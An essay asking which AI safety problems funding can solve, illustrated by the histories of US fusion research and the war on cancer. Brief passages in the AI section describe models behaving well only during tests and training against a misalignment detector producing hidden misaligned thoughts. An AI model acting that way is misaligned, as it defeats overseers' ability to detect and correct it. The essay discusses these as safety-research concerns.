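# Which AI safety problems money can solve and which need new ideas

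## Two ways a research problem can be stuck

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. It is central to AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, theft and accidents. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why alignment is difficult by comparing it to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Developers can likewise spot their models' mistakes easily as long as they understand the work better than the models do.

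So far they mostly have. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the models of that time were fairly well aligned and that people could still review their work directly. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, told the newsletter Transformer in 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" (*No, alignment isn't solved*). Whether money can prepare the field for harder conditions is a practical question, because a lot of it is coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described $40 billion a year that depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public.

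The work divides into at least six subproblems, and three of them look much like ordinary engineering. Measuring dangerous abilities means finding out, preferably before release, whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Securing models means stopping thieves from copying the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Robustness to hostile inputs means that a model keeps to its rules even when someone words a request to trick it into breaking them.

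The remaining subproblems matter most once people can no longer judge a model's work by looking at it. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Hubinger values it because a more capable model can get better at behaving well during a test, but has no obvious way to get better at not thinking about the test. Scalable oversight methods let people or weaker models supervise AI systems that know more than they do, for instance by giving the human checker an AI assistant. Theory that predicts how a system behaves outside training matters because developers can correct only the behaviour they observe, and a model that behaves well in every observed case may do so for reasons that fail elsewhere.

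### Money, ideas and other shortages

A research problem is money-limited if there is a known method for it and more funding, staff or computing power would bring predictable progress. Filling potholes is money-limited because road crews know how to do it, and a town that doubles the budget gets roughly twice as many filled. A problem is idea-limited if specialists expect no known method to work at any budget, so progress depends on a new concept. For example, a novelist may be unable to find the ending of a book, and a larger advance from the publisher would not provide it.

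The line between needing money and needing an idea is not sharp. The larger advance gives the novelist two more years to write, and the ending may come to them in that time. Research salaries likewise buy chances at an idea, though nobody knows in advance how much an idea will cost. AI blurs the line further because money spent on compute (the processing power used to train or run models) now buys some research labour as well. Hubinger thinks it is a very good plan to let AI systems do much of the work on the hard parts of alignment, but he gives several reasons for people to keep working on those parts themselves. One is that people must first align the AI systems that do the research, which may require solving some of the same problems.

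A problem can also be stuck for lack of skilled people, serial time, or the will to adopt a known fix. A new research group needs somebody who can supervise its recruits, and such people take years to train, so a grant cannot staff a group quickly. Serial time is time that extra staff cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment, said in a September 2021 chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that even a breakthrough in alignment would need some minimum of further time before anyone could use it. Finally, a developer may know how to make its model safe but not do so for fear that a rival will release first. More research grants would not help, because the developer does not have a research problem.

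### The argument over buying ideas

Yudkowsky has long held that money does not readily buy progress on alignment. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky complained that more money "just produces more low-quality work", because people prefer projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which rules out real research from the start. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress others were making. On this view, the field cannot recognise real progress if it occurs.

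That last claim matters most, because a funder who cannot tell good work from bad cannot buy good work, however much money they have. Yudkowsky applies this to the idea of paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each. Such people earned their reputations where feedback comes quickly and everyone can see who was right. They may do less well without that feedback, and neither they nor the funders could tell. Yudkowsky has somewhat more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to whoever turns out to have done good work, kept separate from advance payments to people who look promising. But someone must still judge the work later, so such a prize helps only if good alignment work is easier to recognise in hindsight.

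Others in the field assumed the money was available and asked what kept it from producing useful research. They found mostly institutional obstacles. A grantmaker with no selection process attracts many pointless applications, so it checks credentials, previous papers and expert opinion, which favours safe bets. Newcomers without a track record cannot get the grants they need to build one. Organisations grow slowly because each recruit needs a mentor, and new organisations mostly need founders who made their names in existing ones. On this account, funders can buy quite a lot: course materials, training posts long enough for people to produce their own work, and grantmakers with time to spend days on a proposal instead of an hour. Some shortages were practical, as academic safety groups at the time had no large computing clusters and few or no research engineers, and projects sat untouched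 for a year.

One objection to heavy spending is that it changes the work it pays for. If funders can't recognize good work, a larger budget attracts people who are good at impressing them. A fair reply is that small budgets may distort the work more, because they lead to many rejections and each rejected applicant learns to imitate whatever won last time. Neither side has measured the effect, and both could be right about different sizes of budget.

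A bolder answer to Yudkowsky is that the field had barely tried to buy ideas. Governments in the twentieth century spent freely on finding and supporting exceptional mathematicians and physicists, but alignment has had no comparable effort. Nobody has offered every serious researcher a guaranteed income for life, built a network of universities around the subject, or paid for a thorough study of whether the supposedly unteachable habits of mind that alignment demands can be taught. Most of these schemes need far more money than an ordinary grant provides, so small trials are little guide to whether they would work, and the failure of existing grants is weak evidence against them. The problem of recognition remains, since someone still has to decide who counts as exceptional. Unlike the larger schemes, the study of teachability would be cheap, and even a negative result would be useful.

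The dispute continues, and two experienced researchers looking back on years of work could not readily agree on what deserved the money. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives in AI safety discourage ambition, and praised people who had taken risks on directions that led nowhere. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, was not persuaded by the general case and asked which directions Braun meant. Shlegeris named the research group ARC's programme as an ambitious one worth having, but thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field because the people who worked on it could have done something else.

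*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that safety will come from many imperfect layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure, before and after release, rather than from a brilliant idea. If this is right, many problems that seem limited by ideas are really long lists of problems limited by money. That depends mainly on whether alignment resembles aviation safety, where thousands of small improvements add up, or cryptography, where one flaw can undo everything and extra layers of the same weak method add little.

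### Olah's range of difficulty

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph that many people in the field use to say how hard they think alignment is. Its line of possible difficulty has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is a famous question in computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, estimates roughly how much labour each of the middle three would take. These estimates came from AI models, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. The right-hand column below lists what each level of difficulty would imply for a funder.

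| Rung | What solving alignment would take | Labour behind the comparison | Best use of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Methods that already exist | – | Adoption of those methods; AI's other harms |
| Steam engine | Patient repair of faults that people can see | 15,000–30,000 person-years on safety, over two centuries | Engineers, testing, inspection, standards |
| Apollo | A vast programme of research and engineering | About 3.5 million person-years, counting earlier rocketry | As much as the field can absorb, and early, since staff take years to train |
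| P versus NP | A new concept | 3,000–6,000 person-years over 55 years, unfinished | A few rare people on long terms; slower AI development, to give them time |
| Impossible | Nothing would suffice | – | Evidence for a halt, and support for agreeing on one |

The labour column does not rise steadily. P versus NP has taken a tiny fraction of the labour that Apollo did, because few people are able to work on it and nobody knows how to employ a hundred thousand more. *How hard a problem is alignment* concludes that the line measures effort up to Apollo, and past Apollo it measures how badly the problem needs a change of paradigm. That break matters more to a funder than any other point on the line, because a larger budget is the right response to a harder problem only up to Apollo.

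The amount of work done so far cannot show which kind of problem alignment is. The essay estimates that AI safety has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work, which would fit an almost finished steam engine, a rocket programme around 1950, or a mathematical problem on which there has been little progress. It guesses that alignment is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo. Hubinger gives more weight to Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but allows that it could be close. Hubinger would rate alignment as no harder than the steam engine if the only task were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect.

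The comparison to steam engines is misleading in one respect. Engineers learned boiler safety over two hundred years, learning something from each explosion. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* grants that human science could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, but Yudkowsky fears that a sufficiently powerful system allows no second attempt. If so, a problem of steam-engine difficulty would be much harder than the label suggests, and money spent on making failures small and early would be worth more than money spent on the final design.

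Anthropic handles the uncertainty by planning for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios together. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system. Success with today's models is therefore weaker evidence about which scenario we are in than it appears.

### Five tests

Arguments about whether alignment as a whole needs money or new ideas tend to go unsettled, because its parts may differ in how much they need each. Readers can ask five questions about one part at a time.

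1. The plan test: can specialists write a costed plan whose every step uses a known method?
2. The output test: did useful output rise when funding rose?
3. The ground-truth test: is there a cheap, trusted check of whether a result is right?
4. The curve test: does the result improve along a measured curve as compute or staff grow?
5. The history test: did past advances come from planned programmes, or from unplanned finds, often outside the field?

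Answering yes to the first four questions and finding a history of planned advances suggests that the problem is short of money. The opposite answers suggest that it is short of ideas. Mixed answers are common, and each test can mislead.

Controlling an AI system's motives currently fails the plan test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the problem into parts but says that the result is not a step-by-step solution, may not even count as a plan, and needs significant scientific progress first. But a written plan can hide an unsolved problem in a budget line called "research phase", and the total will look just as precise. A missing plan can also mislead, because plenty of practical engineering has advanced through iteration. Anthropic expects safety methods to be very hard to plan in advance and prefers to iterate, treating its plans as short-term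 bets.

The output test depends on the word "useful", which is hard to measure. Papers are easy to count, but Yudkowsky expects money to produce many of them, so a high count wouldn't show that the work is useful. An early count can also make money look useless, because a grant that trains doctoral students may show no results for five years. And progress can attract funding rather than result from it, as when funders move into a subject because somebody has just made it work.

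Ground truth lets a field learn quickly from its mistakes. Hubinger explains why alignment has it now but may lose it. As long as a person can read the record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, researchers can find a fault, change the training and check again. If a system is smarter than its overseers, its faults may be too subtle for anyone to see. Researchers can partly address this by deliberately building models with known flaws, called model organisms, and testing whether a detection method finds those flaws. A method that passes may still miss flaws that nobody thought to plant.

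Having a check does not make a problem money-limited, however. Mathematicians can verify a proof once they have one, but P versus NP has stayed open for half a century. A check that is easy to run may also stop measuring what it once did. MIRI gives the example of a detector for misaligned thoughts. Developers who train a model against the detector partly get better thoughts and partly get misaligned thoughts that the detector misses, and the score improves in both cases.

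The curve test is modelled on AI progress itself. In 2019 several of the people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. This helped to justify the cost of training GPT-3, and it is an unusually clear case of research progress that money can buy. Such curves can mislead in two ways. The quantity measured may be a poor proxy for safety, and the trend may not hold outside the range in which it was measured. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that once models are far beyond human ability "lots of stuff starts breaking down", and a curve drawn on today's models does not show where that happens. The absence of a curve is also ambiguous, since it may only mean that nobody has yet found a good measure.

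The historical evidence is the least certain. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* offers one suggestive case. Most neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI, used to pass their signals through a smooth S-shaped function called a sigmoid. A far simpler function, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, worked better, but the field took decades to discover, validate and adopt it. Anyone could have afforded the experiment. Still, this is one anecdote, and people remember lucky discoveries better than the years of paid work that led up to them. Steam power fits neither category. Scientists developed thermodynamics largely to understand engines that already existed, so a new branch of physics came out of what had looked like a plain engineering job.

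## Nuclear fusion research since the 1976 budget plan

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Governments have tried to generate electricity this way since the early 1950s, but nobody has built a working power plant, and many people blame a lack of funding. Fusion is a useful first case for the five tests because the US government estimated in 1976 what funding would achieve, and then spent far less.

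The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of 100 million degrees or more. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. It must also be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as the heating used. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain how the Lawson criterion relates these three quantities to the energy gain, the ratio of fusion energy out to heating energy in. Their product is the triple product *nTτ*, where *n* is the density, *T* the temperature and *τ* the energy confinement time (roughly, how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped). A power plant needs about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³,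 where one keV is about 12 million degrees. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would reach this at 15 keV if it kept its heat for two seconds.

Physicists had already measured fusion reactions in accelerators when the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that fusion could release enormous energy. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) traces most of the basic approaches back to the 1950s. Holding the plasma in place proved much harder than early researchers had hoped.

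### The 1976 plan

By the mid-1970s the leading design was the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. Soviet physicists had used it to greatly improve confinement in the late 1960s. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding paths, called Logics, and when each might lead to a demonstration reactor.

| Path | Pace of funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
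|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary, steady level | "might never be built" | – |
| Logic II | Moderate growth; projects wait for funds | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated; money a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

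On these figures, going faster would have cost little or nothing extra, except in the crash programme of Logic V. Logic IV is cheaper than Logic II because its laboratories' running costs would have lasted fewer years. Logic V is more expensive because many more machines would have been built in parallel.

In 1980, Congress passed a law that set the goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000 through a 20-year, $20 billion effort. But the energy crisis was ending, and Dean records that the government never carried out the law's provisions. Budgets roughly kept pace with inflation until 1984 and then fell. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, found that Congress kept praising the goal, even in the 1990s, when it gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested for 1996.

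Based on the yearly figures in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, magnetic fusion received about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998. That was 30% of the cost of Logic III and less than half of what even Logic II would have cost by then. In 1995, Logic III called for just over $1 billion and Congress provided about $166 million, both in 1978 dollars.

### Was money the only thing missing?

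The planners had warned that a low, steady budget might never produce a reactor, and it has not produced one. Dean, who chaired the planning committee and so has a stake in the matter, adds that the United States built no major new stepping stone after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which it had started in the 1970s. Congress ordered that machine shut in 1997. Dean thinks that a compact tokamak proposed around 1990, for which the money never came, would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. (At ignition, fusion heats the plasma enough to keep the reaction going.)

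The United States tried only the low-budget path. Its failure, which the planners had predicted, is weak evidence that the higher-budget paths would have succeeded, and the planners did not promise that they would. Under the same Logic III budget, they projected a tokamak reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the results were poor, they planned to reassess and gave no date.

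The planners had reason to be careful, because they were extrapolating a long way. The hot nuclei in tokamaks of the time reached 0.5–1.5 keV, while a reactor needed about 10 keV. Experimenters were heating plasmas with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100 megawatts. The plan listed how heat moves through the plasma as an open problem, and noted that theory predicted this would change significantly at temperatures just above those already reached.

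The planners did not foresee how badly stronger heating would disturb the plasma. In the early 1980s, experimenters found that turbulence carried heat out faster as they put more in, so the confinement time fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power. Since the energy stored in a plasma is the heating power multiplied by the confinement time, quadrupling the power only doubled the stored energy. In 1982, Fritz Wagner's group at the German tokamak ASDEX found a remedy by accident. Above a certain heating power, the edge of the plasma suddenly became a good insulator and the confinement time about doubled. Nobody had predicted this "high-confinement mode", which is now the basis of most tokamak designs. It also introduced a new instability, in which repeated bursts from the plasma's edge could wear away a reactor's wall.

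Under Logic III, the government would have chosen its next big tokamak in 1979, before either discovery, and might well have built the wrong machine. But a better-funded programme would also have had powerful heating sooner, and might have made both discoveries sooner. Underfunding probably explains much of the delay, but 1998 may never have been a realistic date. The American budget was also only part of the worldwide effort. The planners put the US share of the world's fusion labour at about a third, and Europe and Japan went on to build large tokamaks of their own.

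In 1995, a presidential panel thought a demonstration reactor was reasonable by about 2025 if the necessary funds were available, the American Institute of Physics reported. That date was 27 years later than the target in the 1976 plan, though only 19 years had passed.

### Two projects that did get money

The National Ignition Facility in California, which Congress funded mainly for nuclear weapons research, is a fairer test of what money can do. Its 192 laser beams compress a pellet of fuel so violently that it fuses before it flies apart. Federal spending on this approach rose from $175 million in 1991 to $508 million in 1999, while magnetic fusion shrank. In 2004 Dean expected ignition around 2010. Computer simulations had also predicted success, but a dedicated campaign ended in 2012 without ignition. The laboratory needed another decade of work on the pellets, the laser pulses and the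 symmetry of the compression to reach ignition.

On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15. By April 2025 the team had obtained 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of just over four. These figures exclude the energy that the lasers waste. Each shot draws about 300 megajoules from the grid, some 35 times what the best of these shots released, and a power plant would have to fire several times a second. The team has not failed, since it designed the facility to study ignition, but the gain is a poor guide to whether fusion can supply electricity. *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (nuclear-news, September 2026) reported that no fusion experiment had yet made more electricity than its own facility consumed.

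ITER, a tokamak under construction in southern France, should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power that goes into its plasma. Its partners expected to pay about €5 billion when they signed the agreement in 2006. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that European auditors now put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion. In 2024 the project's managers delayed full deuterium-tritium operation from 2035 to 2039.

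Much of this delay came from manufacturing and assembly, and had little to do with plasma physics or a shortage of money. ITER's members insisted on having their own industries make the parts, which must fit together very precisely. In 2022 engineers reported cracked cooling pipes and misshapen joints on pieces of the vacuum vessel, which they had to repair before assembly could continue. A bigger budget can do little to speed up work that must happen in order. Assembly has since gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth of nine sections was in place almost six months early, with the last due about a year later.

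### A material from outside the field

Doubling the magnetic field in a tokamak allows about sixteen times as much fusion power from the same volume, because the pressure the field can hold rises with its square and fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure. The 1976 planners included high-field tokamaks among their options, but they had no practical magnet for a power plant. Copper coils consume enormous amounts of electricity, and the superconductors of the time stopped superconducting when the field grew too strong.

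The answer came from materials science. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM's laboratory in Zurich discovered ceramics that superconduct at unusually high temperatures, and related ceramics also turned out to superconduct in very strong magnetic fields. Manufacturers then spent more than two decades learning to make these brittle materials into long, flexible tape, mostly for uses other than fusion. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its spin-off company Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a large magnet made from the tape at 20 tesla. The company's demonstration tokamak, SPARC, will have a field of about 12 tesla at the centre of the plasma, compared with 5.3 tesla in ITER, and its radius will be less than a third of ITER's.

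Public research mattered here too. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) describes how MIT's federally funded machine, which used strong copper magnets, set a tokamak record in 2016. For the tape to make SPARC plausible, physicists first had to learn how plasmas behave in strong fields.

Investors responded quickly. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) lists rounds of $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Across the industry, companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion in all, according to a survey of 56 firms reported in World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). The federal fusion science programme had $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward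 Commercial Fusion Energy*. The 1976 plan's Logic III would still cost roughly $60–80 billion in today's money, and private investment so far comes to perhaps a fifth of that.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems first planned to finish SPARC in 2025, but the machine has not yet demonstrated net fusion energy. In August 2026 Shankland (2026), writing for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, was still arguing that SPARC would be the second machine, after the one in California, to release more fusion energy than it takes in. A month later Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest order of superconducting tape, for its later commercial plants. Banks (2026) reported in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70% of fusion firms expect commercial electricity by the 2030s, but these firms need to attract investors, which gives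 them a reason to sound optimistic.

### Fusion under the five tests

Fusion partly passes the plan test. The 1976 planners estimated the cost of every machine up to the reactor, but several steps relied on physics that nobody had worked out. Today's plans rely on better-understood physics, but materials that can survive years of neutron bombardment and equipment that breeds tritium inside the reactor still need development.

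Fusion research does better on output when judged over decades. The US magnetic fusion budget rose from $57 million in 1974 to $316 million in 1977, and the American and European tokamaks begun in those years produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power by the mid-1990s. A review after five years would have found mostly unfinished machines.

Fusion experiments are expensive, but their results can be measured reliably. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases neutrons, which instruments can count, so others can check a team's result. The National Ignition Facility's staff knew from these counts in 2012 that their simulations were wrong.

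ITER's *60 years of progress* reports that key measures of plasma performance have improved by a factor of 10,000, and that a power plant requires less than another factor of 10. Progress has leveled off for long periods while the field waited for bigger machines. Wurzel and Hsu also warn that the Lawson criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. For example, a machine can achieve an excellent triple product but break down every week.

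Taken together, the tests suggest that fusion has been limited mainly by money since the 1980s, with a few gaps that only new ideas could fill. Planned programmes built the large tokamaks, but researchers found the high-confinement mode by accident, and the new magnets began in another field of research. Extra money in 1990 could have bought a larger tokamak, but hardly the superconducting tape used in those magnets.

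### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Alignment research, like fusion research, depends on a few very large bets, and funders can wait years to learn whether an approach works. In both fields, managers are tempted to protect the favourite approach when money is short. US fusion managers did this in the 1980s, cutting other magnetic designs to save the tokamak, until scientists who doubted that it would make an economical power plant rebelled in the early 1990s. Such cuts harm a field that isn't sure which idea will work, even if the favourite later succeeds.

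Rival fusion teams can compare their machines on one graph, unlike alignment researchers or cancer researchers, who study many diseases. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their graphs in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, partly because investors had asked for them. An investor who knows little plasma physics can see from these graphs whether a company is a factor of two or a factor of a thousand short. Alignment has no agreed measure like this, so its funders depend much more on expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

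Fusion researchers can also recover from failures. If a tokamak plasma becomes unstable, it cools and the reaction stops. The damage may be expensive to repair, but the team can fix the machine and try again, as researchers have done for seventy years. Alignment researchers can mostly try again after a failure with today's models, but if Yudkowsky is right, they could not do so with a far more powerful one.

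## The American war on cancer since 1971

President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, and Congress has since given cancer research the large, sustained budget that fusion research never had. Cancer is a group of some 200 diseases in which the body's own cells escape the controls on their growth. Nobody in 1971 knew how cells did this, so the Act was in effect an experiment in funding a field that lacked its basic ideas.

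### The promise of a Moon landing

In *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig (1977) credits the idea mainly to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had spent years trying to influence cancer research. She and a few allies got the Senate to set up a panel on the subject in 1970. When the panel reported that December, Senator Ralph Yarborough complained that the government was spending only $200 million a year on cancer research, less than Americans spent on ballpoint pens.

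Nixon took up the cause a month later. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) quotes his call for the kind of effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". Frank Rauscher, a senior virologist at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), told the magazine that the country could realistically cut cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and by two thirds by 2000.

Most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation, as did NCI's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, made the best-known objection. According to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*, he said the plan was like trying to reach the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue in *Moonshot Science* that whether the basic science is already understood explains why some huge projects succeed and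 others fail. Physicists understood nuclear fission before the government paid them to build a bomb, and Apollo's engineers had Newton's physics and German rocketry to work from.

The objection did not hold for some cancers. By 1971 doctors were already giving children with acute leukaemia several drugs at once, to keep the cancer from becoming resistant to any one of them. Newsweek reported that half of these children were alive and well after five years, although the disease had once killed every patient within weeks or months. Doctors had made this progress largely by trial and error, as the builders of steam engines had.

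NCI's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $762 million in 1976, or from about $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion in 2025 prices. By 2025 it was about $7.2 billion, nearly four times the 1971 figure after inflation. The amount of research grew less, because laboratory costs have risen faster than consumer prices.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

NCI already had a programme run like the Moon landing effort. In the 1950s several biologists showed that viruses could cause leukaemia and other tumours in mice. This raised hopes that if viruses also caused human cancers, vaccines might prevent them, Baker writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Virologists such as Macfarlane Burnet objected that nobody had shown such a link in people, according to the Cancer History Project.

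The Special Virus Cancer Program began in 1964 with $10 million a year. Wade's *Special Virus Cancer Program* (*Science*, 1971) reported that the budget had reached $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million (about $380 million in 2025 prices) the year after. If the budget grew steadily, the first eight years cost around $180 million. Administrators borrowed their planning methods from space and military projects. Their charts laid out a path to a cancer vaccine, with five phases, three subphases and "decision points". The plan was detailed, but it depended on there being a human cancer virus to find.

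NIH gave out most of its money as grants reviewed by independent scientists. The virus programme used contracts, and three branch chiefs each controlled at least as much money as NIH's whole virology review committee. Outside scientists sat on the panels that approved contracts. But on the nine-member panel of Robert Huebner, the most energetic of the chiefs, six members held contracts from the programme and two others worked for NCI. Members who voted against a contract had to explain why in writing, while abstentions counted as support. Almost all the scientists who spoke to Wade asked to remain anonymous, and many said they feared losing funds.

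In 1971 three teams in the programme each announced a probable human cancer virus. Huebner's side soon concluded that the first, from Houston, was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells. Scientists in the rival camp called the second a cat virus, because Huebner's contractors had grown the human cancer cells in cats. The third team announced its virus in direct reaction to the second announcement.

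The programme found few human cancer viruses mainly because most human cancers have other causes. Viruses cause about 15% of human cancers, according to the Cancer History Project. The programme's leaders also put much of their effort into retroviruses, which carry their genes as RNA and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. These cause many cancers in mice, cats and chickens but very few in people. The main human cancer viruses include the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer, which Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany identified in the early 1980s, and the hepatitis B virus, which can lead to liver cancer. Vaccines now exist against both, so the original hope was partly right, though mostly for viruses the programme had not concentrated on.

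The programme's tools proved more useful than its plan. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA. The programme was not paying either of them at the time, but it had supplied Baltimore with virus, and it then provided $4.5 million worth of virus to other researchers who wanted to study the enzyme. Few university laboratories could have produced that much themselves.

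In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco used the enzyme to make a radioactive copy of the gene with which a chicken virus causes tumours. They found matching DNA in healthy birds, because the virus had picked up a normal gene from a bird. This meant that cancer could begin with damage to a cell's own genes, with no virus involved. Biologists call the damaged versions oncogenes. Huebner and a colleague had proposed in 1969 that all cells inherit cancer genes left behind by ancient viruses. The gene had in fact passed from bird to virus, but their theory helped to prompt the search. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) traces the theory partly to the programme's own planning.

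The second benefit, entirely unforeseen, was progress against AIDS. Doctors described the first cases in 1981, and within two years virologists had found the cause, the retrovirus HIV. The National Cancer Institute's *How Cancer Research Led to AIDS Breakthroughs* partly credits the virus programme for the expertise in retroviruses that NCI's scientists had by then. In 1971 some cancer researchers had hoped to treat leukaemia by blocking reverse transcriptase. That failed, but the first AIDS drug, AZT, works by blocking HIV's reverse transcriptase. Chemists had first made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug.

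Scientists disagreed about whether the programme was worth its cost. Huebner said that it made discoveries come 10 to 20 times faster, while a scientist close to the programme told Wade that ordinary grants could have bought the same results for between a sixth and a tenth of the money. Both figures were guesses. Baker, who directed NCI in 1971, naturally defends the programme, but James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, also defended it, calling its reputation for failure unfair in 1982. The best argument for the programme is that it paid for materials that everybody needed and nobody else would fund. Its research contracts are harder to defend, since most of the major discoveries came from scientists on ordinary grants.

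### From an odd chromosome to a drug

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, shows how long basic research can take to help patients. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford in Philadelphia noticed that these patients' cancer cells contained an unusually small chromosome. In 1973 Janet Rowley in Chicago worked out that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. During the 1980s several groups found that the exchange joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the joined gene produces an enzyme that never switches off, which keeps the cell dividing. They recognised ABL because a mouse leukaemia virus carries a version of it.

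Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy then made a molecule, imatinib, that blocks the enzyme. Brian Druker in Oregon showed in 1996 that it killed the leukaemia cells and left most normal ones alone. Of the first 54 patients to take an adequate dose, 53 regained normal blood counts. US regulators approved the drug in 2001, 41 years after Nowell and Hungerford's observation. In the main trial, 83% of those who started on imatinib were alive ten years later, whereas only about 22% of American patients in the mid-1970s survived for five years.

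More money might have shortened some of these steps, but nobody in 1971 could have budgeted for them, because each depended on the results of the one before. The drug works unusually well because a single faulty enzyme drives the disease. Most common tumours have many mutations, and drugs that target one of them often stop working after a few months or years.

Treatments that use the immune system developed in a similar way. Newsweek noted in 1971 that many tumours seem to carry markers that ought to provoke an immune attack, and that no one knew why the attack failed. In the 1990s, immunologists studying how the body restrains its own immune cells found part of the answer. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, which remove the restraint, reached patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, in 2011. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the death rate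 from melanoma had been flat for 25 years before it fell by almost 6% a year between 2013 and 2017. Drugs that block a common melanoma mutation arrived at about the same time and also contributed to the fall. On the history test, then, the best new treatments seem to have come from ideas that arose outside any plan.

### Why fewer Americans die of cancer

The age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by 34% between its 1991 peak and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. But the rate had risen by about 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, while NCI's budget grew, so in 2023 it was less than 30% below its 1975 level. By then the United States had still not met the target that Rauscher thought realistic for 1980.

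Death rates are a safer measure of progress against cancer than five-year survival rates. Earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without delaying any deaths, because the five years start sooner. Of Americans diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s, 49% survived for five years, compared with 70% of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. Five-year survival for prostate cancer rose from 68% to 97% in two decades, partly because a blood test found many tumours before they caused symptoms, but the death rate did not begin to fall until 1993.

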